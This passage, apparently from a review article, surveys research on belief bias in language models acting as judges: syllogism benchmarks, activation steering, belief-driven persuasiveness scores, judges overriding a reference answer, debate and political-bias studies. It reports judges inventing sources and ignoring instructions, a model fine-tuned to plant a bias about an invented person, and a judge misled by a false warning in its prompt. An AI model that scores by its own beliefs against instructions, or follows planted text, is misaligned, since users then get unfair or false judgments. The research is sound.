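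The contest defined the content effect differently from Bertolazzi and colleagues. It averaged the sizes of four gaps in accuracy, ignoring their direction. Two of the gaps are between plausible and implausible arguments, and two are between valid and invalid ones, so half of the measure reflects a general tendency to favour one answer. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, report an extreme case. In one version of their system, a language model translated each argument into logical notation and a theorem prover decided whether it was valid. Translation errors usually made valid arguments look invalid, so the system judged 98% of invalid arguments correctly but only 52% of valid ones. Plausibility changed the system's accuracy by less than four points, yet the system had a content effect of 26 and a score of 17.

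Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, a paper by another team of entrants, show that the score is too sensitive for the size of the test. The main English test had 191 arguments, or about 48 of each kind. Even a system that plausibility never influences will make slightly more mistakes on one kind than another by chance. Because the measure ignores direction, these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling out. For an unbiased system with accuracy *a*, expressed as a proportion, and *N* arguments of each kind, they derive an expected content effect of about

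200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) ÷ π*N*)

A single mistake in the English test produces a content effect of about 1 and lowers a perfect score of 100 to about 58. An unbiased system that is right 98% of the time can be expected to show a content effect of about 2.3, which reduces its score to 45. Kartáč and colleagues simulated many unbiased systems and found that only four entries had content effects too large to attribute to chance.

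At this level of accuracy, flaws in the answer key also affect the score. Their own system made 21 errors on 500 training examples set aside to check it, and they judged that ten of these were mistakes in the key. They attributed six of its ten errors in the final test to ambiguity about which rules of logic applied. The combined score can therefore identify systems with large biases, but it gives little indication of which of two good systems is less biased.

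### Whether reasoning at length removes the effect

Bertolazzi and colleagues had ten open models from the Qwen and Gemma families judge syllogisms about things like labradors, dogs and canines. Each model answered once with a single word and once after reasoning step by step. The table shows five of the models, with all figures in percentage points. The two middle columns show how much accuracy each model lost in its one-word answers when belief conflicted with logic.

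| Model | Loss on valid arguments | Loss on invalid arguments | Content effect, immediate answer | Content effect, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 12.3 | 41.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39.1 | 30.5 | 34.8 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.4 | 6.2 | 21.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemma3-27B | 24.0 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 2.1 |

Reasoning reduced the content effect in nine of the ten models, often to almost nothing. The exception, Qwen3-32B, had only a small effect without reasoning. The prompt told the Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning concise, so they did not need to reason for very long to overcome the bias.

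The immediate answers also reverse the asymmetry that Lampinen and colleagues found. In nine of the ten models, belief had more influence on valid arguments than on invalid ones, and in the tenth the two were equal. The models' main error was rejecting valid arguments with false conclusions, rather than accepting invalid arguments with true ones. A test that checks only for the classic human error, accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is true, could therefore miss most of a model's bias. The valid arguments with false conclusions also had false premises, such as "All canines are cats", which may have led the models to reject them. But the same was true in the earlier study, so the false premises can't explain why the pattern changed.

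Poddar and colleagues seem to disagree about the effect of reasoning, since telling their models to think step by step made no reliable difference. But the same prompt told the models to respond with exactly one word, which left little room to write out any reasoning. Some of the models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, reason before answering anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6 all got at least 99% of the syllogisms right, with gaps of less than two points between problems where belief and logic agreed and problems where they conflicted. These models date from 2025, and their successors probably show even smaller gaps.

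Akinfaderin and Diallo report that adding step-by-step reasoning to the worked examples in a prompt raised the content effect of Llama 4 Maverick from 3.8 to 10.1. The comparison used only 200 syllogisms. The formula from Kartáč and colleagues gives an expected content effect of nearly 6 for an unbiased model with 85% accuracy on a test of that size, so the increase may be partly or wholly due to chance.

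Small models are less dependable. Kartáč and colleagues asked a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to judge the contest's syllogisms directly. It was right 84% of the time, with a content effect of 14.7 by the contest's measure. Bertolazzi and colleagues found almost no content effect in Qwen3-4B after reasoning. Some of the difference may come from the contest's broader measure and its faulty answer key. The contest also used more varied wording, such as "It is certain that no fish belong to the class of mammals", while the arguments about labradors followed a fixed pattern.

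*A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) found that some models still didn't follow modern logic rigorously after reinforcement learning, the usual way of training models to reason. In Aristotle's logic, "all unicorns have horns" implies that some unicorns exist, but in modern logic it doesn't, so a model that follows one system can seem to make mistakes when judged by the other.

Experimenters should also be careful about inferring the benefit of reasoning from its length. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studied how models' values affect their numerical estimates, found that on eight of nine questions, Claude Opus 4.7 showed less bias when it reasoned for longer. However, most models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that they disfavoured. Such an estimate could therefore have caused both the longer reasoning and the lower bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues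 avoided this problem by controlling whether a model reasoned and testing it on the same arguments with and without reasoning.

### Validity and plausibility inside the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause of content effects in the models' activations. They recorded the activations just before a model gave its verdict, averaged them separately for "valid" and "invalid" answers, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a vector pointing from "invalid" to "valid". They made a second vector in the same way from a task in which the model judged statements such as "Some dogs are cats" true or false. In both tasks they sorted the activations by the model's own answers rather than the correct ones.

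They then compared the directions of the two vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the two models they describe most fully, the validity and truth vectors had a similarity of 0.48 to 0.64. As a check, they also compared the validity vector with vectors for whether a request was harmless and whether one term was broader than another, and found little similarity (−0.17 to 0.13). Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in the similarity between the validity and truth vectors was associated with an increase of about 5.6 points in the content effect.

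To test whether the overlap could cause errors, they changed each model's activations while it judged an argument's validity, adding the truth vector if the model was about to answer "invalid" and subtracting it if the model was about to answer "valid". At the most responsive layer, this reversed more than three quarters of the verdicts in nine of the ten models and about half in the tenth. The validity vector likewise changed the models' answers about truth. Pushing the activations away from the truth task and towards the validity task cut the content effect of Qwen2.5-32B from 34.8 points to 7.2, with no loss of accuracy.

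The experiment shows that a signal for truth can change a verdict on validity, but not that it normally does. Both "valid" and "true" are approving answers, so the two vectors may be similar partly because they both reflect a general tendency to approve. The low similarity with harmlessness is only weak evidence against this, because calling a request harmless differs from agreeing with a statement.

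The overlap was also about as large when models reasoned step by step, although their content effects were much smaller. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to separate the two concepts. It may instead reduce the overlap's influence on the verdict by giving the model a written derivation to rely on. If so, the bias could return when a judge has to answer immediately or when a problem has no clear procedure.

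Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the training text. The valid arguments people write usually have true premises, so the text contains few valid arguments for false conclusions. This resembles Lampinen and colleagues' second explanation, that models learn to predict what is believable. Neither study altered the training text to test the idea.

### From syllogisms to real arguments

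Traditional logic recognises only 24 valid forms of syllogism. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, got a perfect combined score by having a program identify each argument's form and look it up in a table. No such table exists for arguments about immigration or drug safety, where a judge has to decide whether the evidence is relevant, whether the sources are reliable and what the argument has left out. A model that has learned to set its beliefs aside when checking syllogisms may not do so when making these decisions.

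Reasoning may also help less where there is no procedure to follow. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models on 30 management scenarios covering six other biases, including confirmation bias. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a detail that should not affect the decision. Models that reasoned were no less influenced by these details than comparable models that didn't, and no model became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer. With only five scenarios for each bias, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, and most of the biases ran in the opposite direction to those seen in humans. The result still doesn't support the idea that reasoning removes bias in general. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark on how models revise their beliefs, also found confirmation bias in most of the models it covered.

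The beliefs in these experiments are also unusual. Labradors are dogs almost by definition, and nobody believes otherwise. The experiments therefore can't show how a model treats an argument against a view to which it assigns 70% confidence, or against a view that its training favours on a question that divides people.

In a debate about what is true, a judge that rejects a valid argument for a false conclusion does no harm, because the conclusion should be rejected anyway. The error does harm only when the judge's belief is mistaken, and experiments that use only well-known facts never test that case.

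Syllogisms are also of little use for studying uneven scrutiny, because an argument with two premises contains at most one logical gap and the judge does not have to search for it.

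## Judges that favour arguments agreeing with their trained beliefs

Model judges score essays, answers and debate speeches far more often than syllogisms. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give such texts higher scores when the texts agree with beliefs the models learned in training. Its dataset, ConvinceQA, contains 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims. Of the claims, 473 are matters of opinion, 442 are misinformation and 348 are harmful, such as stereotypes about social groups.

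### Claims that differ by one word

The simplest test uses pairs of one-sentence claims in which one negates the other, such as "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19". Neither claim gives a reason, and human raters gave both the lowest score for persuasiveness, 1 out of 7. A model judge gave the false claim 1 and the true one 6. It praised the true claim for "its reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", although the sentence contains no evidence.

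Every model showed the same pattern. For harmful claims, with the basic prompt, the average gap between the scores for a claim and its negation ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B. The largest average gap was 3.4 points, for Tulu 3 on misinformation, which is more than half of the six-point maximum. Zahraei and colleagues also found that a bare claim the models agreed with could outscore a well-crafted argument against it.

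The study covered 15 models, most with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). DeepSeek V3.2 is many times larger, and its gap of 2.51 was among the widest. GPT-4o mini had a gap of 1.57. Size didn't seem to help within model families either. Gemma 2 had almost the same gap with 27 billion parameters as with 9 billion, and Qwen2.5 had a wider gap with 32 billion (1.51) than with 7 billion (1.05). None of these was a leading model by late 2026, and Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) warn in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a score can move just because a different model is judging. These gaps may therefore not be a good guide to how stronger judges behave.

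### Whether the judges misunderstood

The gap would not be bias if the judges reasonably interpreted "persuasive" as "likely to be accepted", since readers do accept that bleach cures nothing. One judge gave a bare claim a 6 because it was a "generally accepted truth", although it noted the lack of evidence. Safety training could also explain the gap, because developers train models not to endorse dangerous claims and a high score can look like an endorsement. The judge that gave the bleach claim a 1 described it as dangerous as well as unfounded.

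Zahraei and colleagues therefore tried four versions of the prompt, including one that told the models to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed. None closed the gap on harmful claims or misinformation. The table shows the range of average gaps across the four prompts for Tulu 3 8B after each of three training stages.

| After this stage of training | Gap on harmful claims | Gap on misinformation |
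|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.76 to 1.99 | 2.40 to 2.44 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 2.34 to 2.44 | 3.07 to 3.41 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 2.38 to 2.48 | 2.97 to 3.42 |

For this model, changing the prompt never moved the gap by as much as half a point. Across all the models, instructions to set agreement aside widened the gap in 35–43% of conditions. An instruction with no effect would widen it by chance in about half of them, so the instructions seem to have helped a little more often than they hurt. Small models may be bad at following subtle instructions, which would explain why the gap persisted but not why it always favoured the claims they were trained to believe.

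The table also shows when the gap grew. It was already large after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. With the basic prompt, the gap on misinformation then widened by 35% during direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. It changed little in the last stage, in which the model earns rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

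Zahraei and colleagues attribute the gap to the training data rather than the training method, because the gap remained each time the method changed. But the data changed along with the method, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The comparison also covers only one family of models and begins after pretraining on ordinary text, which may have produced much of the gap.

### An invented person

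Judges might favour arguments that agree with their beliefs because those beliefs are true. A judge that marks down the claim that bleach cures COVID-19, for example, at least has its facts right. To test this explanation, Zahraei and colleagues needed claims with no facts behind them, so they invented a man called Dr Soriel Anvik. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, on 1,002 documents that praised him and, separately, on 836 that criticised him, then compared the ratings before and after training.

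After the model was trained on praise of Soriel Anvik, a fictional person, its ratings of unsupported compliments such as "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose by about 1.2 points on average, and its ratings of stronger arguments against him fell by about 1.1. After training on criticism of him, its ratings of unsupported insults rose by 1.3 points and those of compliments fell by 1.7. Because Anvik does not exist, the difference can't be due to one version of the model knowing more about him. Training also hadn't made the model more generous or more severe overall, since ratings of compliments and insults moved in opposite directions. What a model has learned about a subject can therefore change its ratings even when there are no facts for it to get right.

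Some individual ratings moved by six points, but the averages are a better guide, because the model's ratings were erratic before training and a rating that starts at one end of the scale can only move towards the other. The original model gave "Soriel Anvik is smart" a 1 and "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" a 7, perhaps under different prompts, though neither sentence contains an argument.

The documents were evidence within the fiction, so the model could fairly have used them to decide whether Anvik is honest. But they don't make "Soriel Anvik is honest" a good argument, so a judge assessing only rhetoric should ignore them.

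The training was also crude, with 40 passes through the praise and up to 500 through the criticism. It may have taught the model to associate a name with approval or disapproval rather than to hold an opinion about a person. The distinction hardly matters to someone who relies on the judge. Zahraei and colleagues point out that a model fine-tuned on documents praising a company may later favour arguments for that company, and that standard tests of ability wouldn't reveal this.

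### Essays, documents and debate speeches

Zahraei and colleagues repeated the test on three other tasks, with seven models, 100 false claims and 100 harmful stereotypes. When the models marked well-written essays with the same structure but different conclusions, Gemma 2 9B scored the essays arguing for harmful conclusions 3.40 points lower, GPT-4o mini 2.76 points lower, and Llama 3.1 8B only 0.24 points lower. Some of this difference may be fair, because an essay that defends a stereotype needs reasons, and a marker can deduct points for false ones. That explanation doesn't apply to the bare claims, which gave no reasons.

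In the fact-checking task, the models often ignored an authoritative document when it supported a claim that contradicted their training. On misinformation, the researchers' measure of this was 90% for Gemma 2 9B, 89% for Llama 3.1 8B, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 19% for OLMo 3 7B. This is the weakest evidence of bias in the study, because a fact-checker should refuse to believe a document that says bleach cures COVID-19. Ignoring the document would be an error only if the task were to report what it supports.

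Llama 3.1 8B overrode documents almost as often as any model but barely penalised essays for their conclusions. A developer who tested it on essays alone would have thought it nearly unbiased.

In the debate task, two speakers gave speeches with the same structure, and the researchers swapped their positions to cancel out any preference for the first or second speaker. In debates about the stereotypes, Gemma 2 9B scored speakers for the side the researchers counted as true 2.22 points higher than their opponents. The gap was 2.05 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for OLMo 3 7B, but OLMo's rose to 2.86 when the prompt asked for explicit reasoning. In that reasoning, OLMo cited factual accuracy rather than how the speakers had argued.

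A judge deciding which answer is true may start out favouring one side, and since the two speeches were equally good, the debate gave it no reason to switch. The gap therefore measures the size of one side's starting advantage. It doesn't show whether a better speech from the other side would have overcome that advantage.

### Marking by a wrong answer key

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave judges a task in which their own knowledge should play no part. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and must decide whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. Lee and colleagues replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell, an American actor. A judge that follows the reference should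 accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

Lee and colleagues did this with about 3,450 questions from four existing datasets and tested 13 judges. Random swaps, like the one above, used an answer of the same type from another question. Plausible swaps used wrong answers suggested by GPT-5, such as the claim that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers rather than volcanoes. They kept only swaps that conflicted with what the judges believed.

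With random swaps on science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. Half of the candidate answers match the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. The next table shows how often each judge accepted each kind of answer to these questions.

| Judge | Accepted false answers that matched the false reference | Accepted true answers that contradicted it |
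|---|---|---|
| Ideal judge, following the reference | 100% | 0% |
| Judge using only its own knowledge | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to judges relying too much on their own knowledge. That fits Llama 3.3 70B fairly well, but GPT-4o rejected most false answers that matched the reference and most true answers that didn't, as if an answer had to be true and also agree with the reference. Its knowledge led it to reject the false answers but not to accept the true ones.

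Unclear instructions may account for some of this failure. A human marker who found Bing Russell in the answer key would suspect a misprint and might reasonably ignore it. Lee and colleagues tested a prompt that told GPT-4o to base its verdict only on the reference. On the science questions, this reduced the fall in accuracy from 48.7 points to 34.1 with random swaps, and from 22.0 to 20.2 with plausible ones. By that measure, unclear instructions explain about 30% of the failure with random swaps and less than a tenth with plausible ones. The rest meets the criteria for bias, because a belief still affected the verdict after the instruction had made it irrelevant.

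Another test by Lee and colleagues is harder to interpret. They took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the new reference. They conclude that judges can do the task when the reference agrees with their knowledge. But accuracy was almost the same with the original reference, which contradicted the judge's answer, so disagreement alone doesn't make a judge abandon the reference. The judge probably also has to be confident in its own answer, or the reference has to be absurd. In line with this, accuracy fell further on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly.

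That last result also limits the practical harm. Overruling the reference does the most damage when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. This is most likely with fast-changing facts, where judges deferred to the reference most readily.

Models trained to reason did much better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. On the science questions with random swaps, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so this failure is probably rare in the best current judges. Size alone didn't prevent the failure, and asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss on the science questions with random swaps to 66.2 points.

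Although model judges can give too little weight to a reference answer, they can also give a comment in the prompt more weight than their own findings. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could use tools to check another system's work. It confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, but still failed the work because its prompt contained a false warning from a supposed expert. It gave a score of 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the warning.

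### Debaters' beliefs and judges' beliefs

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports that models won more debates when they argued for what they believed, but that a model judge rated their arguments against those beliefs as better made.

Carro and colleagues started with 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe or whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They put each question to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash several times in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently. The four models then debated one another. In one format, both debaters wrote each round at the same time, and every model argued both sides of every question. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, read each debate and decided which stance was right.

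All four debaters did better when they defended their own beliefs, and consultants also won more often when they did so. To compare the quality of the arguments, Carro and colleagues took ones that the same model had written for and against its belief on the same question. They asked GPT-5-chat, which wasn't told the model's belief, to choose between them on relevance, clarity, evidence and how much they attacked the other side. It tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant, better supported and more aggressive.

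Both results can hold because the judges did different tasks. Haiku chose an answer after a whole debate, while GPT-5-chat compared how well individual arguments were made. A model needs little argument to show that a judge should refuse a bribe. To defend accepting one, it has to find examples and attack the obvious objection, which can produce a more elaborate argument that still loses. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may have a similar effect in people, whose lies are often longer and more detailed than the truth, but they say it is unclear how far this applies to AI.

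Carro and colleagues studied the debaters' beliefs and never measured the judge's, which were the focus of Zahraei and colleagues and Lee and colleagues. Yet the beliefs of the judge, Haiku, may explain why the debaters won. In the simultaneous debates, Haiku judged each question 24 times, with different debaters on each side, and chose the same stance 84.5% of the time on average. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that its prior beliefs mattered a great deal, although some stances may also have been easier to defend.

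If Haiku agrees with the debaters about bribes, as models with similar training probably would, it would tend to choose the stance they believe in, regardless of who defends it or how well. Debaters would then win more often when arguing for their own beliefs, even if believing a stance did nothing to improve their arguments. The higher win rate therefore doesn't establish that sincere debaters are more persuasive, which must be true for honesty to have an advantage in debate.

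It also does not establish that Haiku was biased. The prompt included instructions to choose the right stance, which allows a judge to use what it knows, but also to decide based on the arguments provided. A judge could reach different verdicts depending on which instruction it followed.

If GPT-5-chat shares the debaters' beliefs, its choices could be evidence against belief bias, because it preferred arguments for conclusions it rejects. Zahraei and colleagues found the reverse. GPT-5-chat was a stronger judge than most of theirs, and it compared two arguments on named criteria instead of scoring one for persuasiveness. Either difference might have affected the result. But the researchers would need GPT-5-chat's own answers to the 145 questions to know whether it was being fair to views it rejects or favouring views it holds.

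In the consultancies and in debates where the models took turns, the models wrote for an imaginary judge whose personality was meant to clash with their beliefs. The real judge had no such personality. Arguments against a model's belief therefore suited the imaginary judge, which may have made them better.

### Political leanings

Political questions rarely have a known correct answer, so a judge's preference is hard to justify with facts. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many studies in which models leaned mildly or strongly left when they answered political questions. There is less evidence about how models judge other people's politics. The same review cites work in which models rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible, authoritative and objective than right-leaning ones. This would be bias if the outlets were equally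 reliable, which the ratings alone can't establish.

In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) gave three model judges (Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) three control texts: one clearly left-leaning, one clearly right-leaning and one balanced. The judges scored each text's political position from −100 (entirely right) to 100 (entirely left). The average scores were 50.1 for the left-leaning text, −62.3 for the right-leaning one and 15.5 for the balanced one. The judges therefore placed the right-leaning text further from the centre than the left-leaning one. This doesn't mean that they rated it as worse, although Khetan and Khetan say that the judges "strongly penalize right responses".

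There was also only one text of each kind, and the right-leaning text may have been more extreme than the left-leaning one. Khetan and Khetan's scale, which adds up ten traits, may partly explain the balanced text's score. It appears to count nuanced pragmatism as a liberal trait and moral certainty as a conservative one, and a balanced text would tend to show more nuance than certainty. The judges agreed closely, though they came from three companies and Khetan and Khetan had picked them for their different leanings. That suggests the texts or the scale contributed to the uneven scores. The result doesn't meet the criteria for bias, which would require judges to score the quality of many pairs of texts that people on both sides consider equally good.

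Some of the paired claims from Zahraei and colleagues differ only in the group they mention. Gemma 2 9B rated "Black people should be allowed to own property" 7 out of 7 for persuasiveness. It rated the same sentence about white people 1 out of 7, on the grounds that the sentence perpetuates racism. Nearly everyone accepts both statements, so neither truth nor popularity explains the gap. If Gemma also agrees with both, as it presumably does, this isn't belief bias in the strict sense. The model may have learned to associate racist writing with sentences about what white people should be allowed to do.

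Zahraei and colleagues looked for a cause in two datasets that developers use for safety training. WildJailbreak contains 42 claims of white superiority that models should refuse to support, and WildGuardMix contains 157. Neither contains any claims of Black superiority. Training on this imbalance could make a model more likely to reject claims that name one group, but nobody trained a model on balanced data to see if the gap disappeared. The property example is a single striking case, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

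The same method can expose preferences that direct questions miss. GPT-4o mini declined to say whether atheists or Jews were more moral, but it gave "Atheists are moral" 5 for persuasiveness, "Muslims are moral" 3 and "Jews are moral" 2. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference on questions where people have no consensus. Models that gave fairly neutral answers themselves were more likely to take sides when they judged others' answers.

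Asking a model about a specific issue is a better test of its position on that issue than a general political questionnaire. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) put 75 policy questions from a Swiss voting guide to 66 models and found that the models agreed more with left-wing members of parliament than with right-wing ones. Barmettler then had nine leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, and the leftward pattern did not recur. Two of the models voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, whether these were progressive or conservative. As judges, such models might favour whichever side opposed a change, a bias that the questionnaire results would not predict.

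Experimenters can sometimes avoid this problem by hiding details the judge might have views about. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 compared pairs of answers about international conflicts for signs of favouring one country. Its scores changed only slightly when the researchers masked the countries' identities, and scores from a second judge, GLM-4.7, supported the same main conclusions. This is good evidence that the judge's views of particular countries had little influence on that task. But finding inconsistencies between two answers is closer to checking a syllogism than to deciding which country has the better case.

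## Whether models look harder for faults in unwelcome arguments

A judge may give a low score to an unwelcome argument, meaning one that contradicts its prior belief, because it searched that argument harder and found more faults. Or it may find the same faults on both sides but not count them against an argument whose conclusion it agrees with. Only the first is uneven scrutiny, and the rating gaps that Zahraei and colleagues measured could come from either. The difference matters in a debate because an opponent can point out faults that the judge didn't look for, but can't make the judge count them in its score.

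### How people search for faults

Edwards and Smith proposed an account of what happens when someone evaluates an argument:

1. Reading the argument automatically brings related material to mind, including the reader's own view.
2. If the argument conflicts with that view, the reader deliberately searches memory for ways to undermine it. If it agrees, the reader skips this search.
3. The search turns up beliefs and arguments that count against the premises or the conclusion.
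4. The reader combines these with any other considerations and decides how strong the argument is.

If this is right, people should spend longer on unwelcome arguments and think of more to say about them, mostly refutations.

In the first experiment, 54 students at the University of Michigan read 14 short arguments, one for and one against each of seven proposals. They had stated their own views at least four weeks earlier. For example, the argument for abolishing the death penalty was that courts might sentence innocent people to death, and the argument for keeping it was that a person sentenced to death will never commit another crime. The instructions told students to rate only how well the conclusion followed from the premise, and a computer timed their reading. Afterwards, students saw one of the two conclusions on each issue and had three minutes to write down whatever came to mind.

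On five of the seven issues, students spent longer reading arguments against their own view and rated them about half as strong as arguments for it. On these issues, students who disagreed with a conclusion also listed more refutations of it than students who agreed. The total number of thoughts they listed was clearly higher on only three issues. The two issues with no effect were the execution of murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers. Edwards and Smith suggest that students were less familiar with these issues, but students rated their knowledge of gay adoption almost as low, and that issue did show the effect.

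The second experiment tested the role of emotion. Edwards and Smith chose 85 students at Brown University who clearly supported or opposed the death penalty and had scored near the average on a test of facts about it. All of them read the argument for abolition. Supporters of the death penalty listed an average of 4.0 refutations, compared with 1.1 from opponents. Supporters with strong feelings rated the argument lower and listed more refutations than those who held the same view calmly. They also more often restated the same objection in different words.

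These results show that extra effort and low ratings occurred together, but not that the effort caused the ratings. Students listed their thoughts after rating the arguments, so some may have been justifying a judgment they had already made.

Edwards and Smith partly defend the bias as rational, because looking for a fallacy takes effort and is more likely to succeed when the conclusion seems improbable. That defence is weaker for a model judge, which needs only some extra computation to check both sides equally. The defence also doesn't justify treating a repeated objection as a new one.

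### What to measure in a model

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word it reads whether or not it agrees, so it has no direct counterpart to reading time. The nearest equivalent is the length of the reasoning it writes before its verdict. *Value Leakage* found that most models reasoned for longer after a first estimate they disfavoured, but they were reconsidering their own estimates, not examining someone else's argument.

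Experimenters can also count the objections a model raises to each argument. They would need to identify repeated objections, which Edwards and Smith analysed separately, and allow for the possibility that a model told to list weaknesses will list some for any text.

Even then, a higher count might not reflect a harder search. Edwards and Smith considered a rival explanation, that people have more material in memory supporting their own side. If that were the whole explanation, people would think of equally many things about welcome and unwelcome arguments, but they didn't. The explanation is more plausible for language models, because their training text contains more objections to unpopular claims. A model could write equally long assessments of both sides and still produce more and better objections to one of them.

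The most informative measure is the share of planted flaws that the judge finds in arguments on each side. The experimenter puts a known error into an argument and checks whether the judge reports it, so there is a right answer to compare with.

Emotional conviction is harder to find an equivalent for in language models. One option is to compare claims that a model rejects with equal confidence but was trained to handle differently for safety reasons, such as a dangerous medical claim and a harmless historical error. If the model searched harder for faults in arguments for the dangerous claim, its confidence alone couldn't explain the difference.

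### Noticing a fault and excusing it

Zahraei and colleagues analysed the reasons eight models gave for scoring an unsupported one-sentence claim 5 or more out of 7. In 88% of cases, the judge acknowledged that the claim lacked evidence but scored it highly anyway, usually because the claim was true. In 11%, the judge credited the claim with unnamed studies or a scientific consensus that the sentence didn't mention. In the remaining 1%, it invented a specific source. One judge, for example, praised the sentence "Vaccines do not cause autism" for citing work by the National Academy of Sciences.

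In most of these cases, the judge had found the fault. The opposite claims were equally unsupported but scored much lower, so the difference must come mainly from how heavily the judge penalized the fault or how much credit it gave for truth. Inventing evidence is closer to failing to detect the fault, since a judge that treats an unsupported sentence as citing studies has missed what is wrong with it.

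However, these cases provide little evidence about effort. A bare claim's main fault is its lack of evidence, which a judge can notice without searching. The analysis also covered only claims with high scores, so it can't show how hard the judges looked for faults in arguments they disliked. A judge could forgive missing evidence in a welcome claim and also search an unwelcome essay more thoroughly.

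*DERELAB*, published in August 2026, separates recognising counter-evidence from acting on it. Each test is a conversation about invented things. It might begin with a rule that tools are generally made of titanium, add that a Zibber is a tool, and ask whether the Zibber is made of titanium. The model then receives new facts one at a time, such as that the Zibber is an exception. In tests with general rules like this one, the model must say after each fact whether the conclusion holds and whether the fact strengthened it, weakened it or had no effect. Other tests concern properties that pass down a hierarchy of categories, and ask only whether the conclusion holds.

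The benchmark's bias gap is a model's accuracy after a fact that supports the conclusion minus its accuracy after one that defeats it. The gap covers turns on which the model had just accepted the conclusion. The table shows it in percentage points for six of the nine models, one of them tested in two modes.

| Model | Gap with general rules | Gap with hierarchies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
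| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, extended thinking | 1 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8 | 18 |

GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the correct new answer only 20.3% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. Failure to notice the evidence can't explain these results. Extended thinking almost eliminated the gap in Qwen3-32B, but GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and still had a large gap with general rules.

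These figures overstate how reliably the models recognised the evidence. When the researchers asked about the effect of the new fact first, Gemma 4 31B labelled only 26.4% of the defeating facts correctly, down from 97.0%. Qwen3-32B without extended thinking fell from 80.3% to 41.4%, and its bias gap grew to 82 points. These models seem to have worked out what the fact implied partly by answering the other question first, so whether a judge recognises a fault may depend on how it is asked.

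The gap may also reflect a tendency to repeat the last answer instead of a preference for the conclusion. The right answer is still yes after a supporting fact but changes to no after a defeating one. A model that always repeated its last answer would get every supporting turn right and every defeating turn wrong, for a gap of 100 points. GPT-5.1 came close to this, getting only 3.5% of the defeating turns right. A model with a general tendency to say yes would also show a gap. Turns on which a new fact restored a conclusion the model had rejected would help to separate these explanations. The benchmark can generate such turns, but the bias gap doesn't include them.

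*DERELAB* also gives the model each piece of evidence in a single sentence, so it tests how the model weighs evidence, whereas the rule-discovery tasks in *Failing to Falsify* (2026) require a model to look for it. Because the objects in *DERELAB* are invented, the model's beliefs about them come from the conversation rather than from training.

### Giving a model a motive

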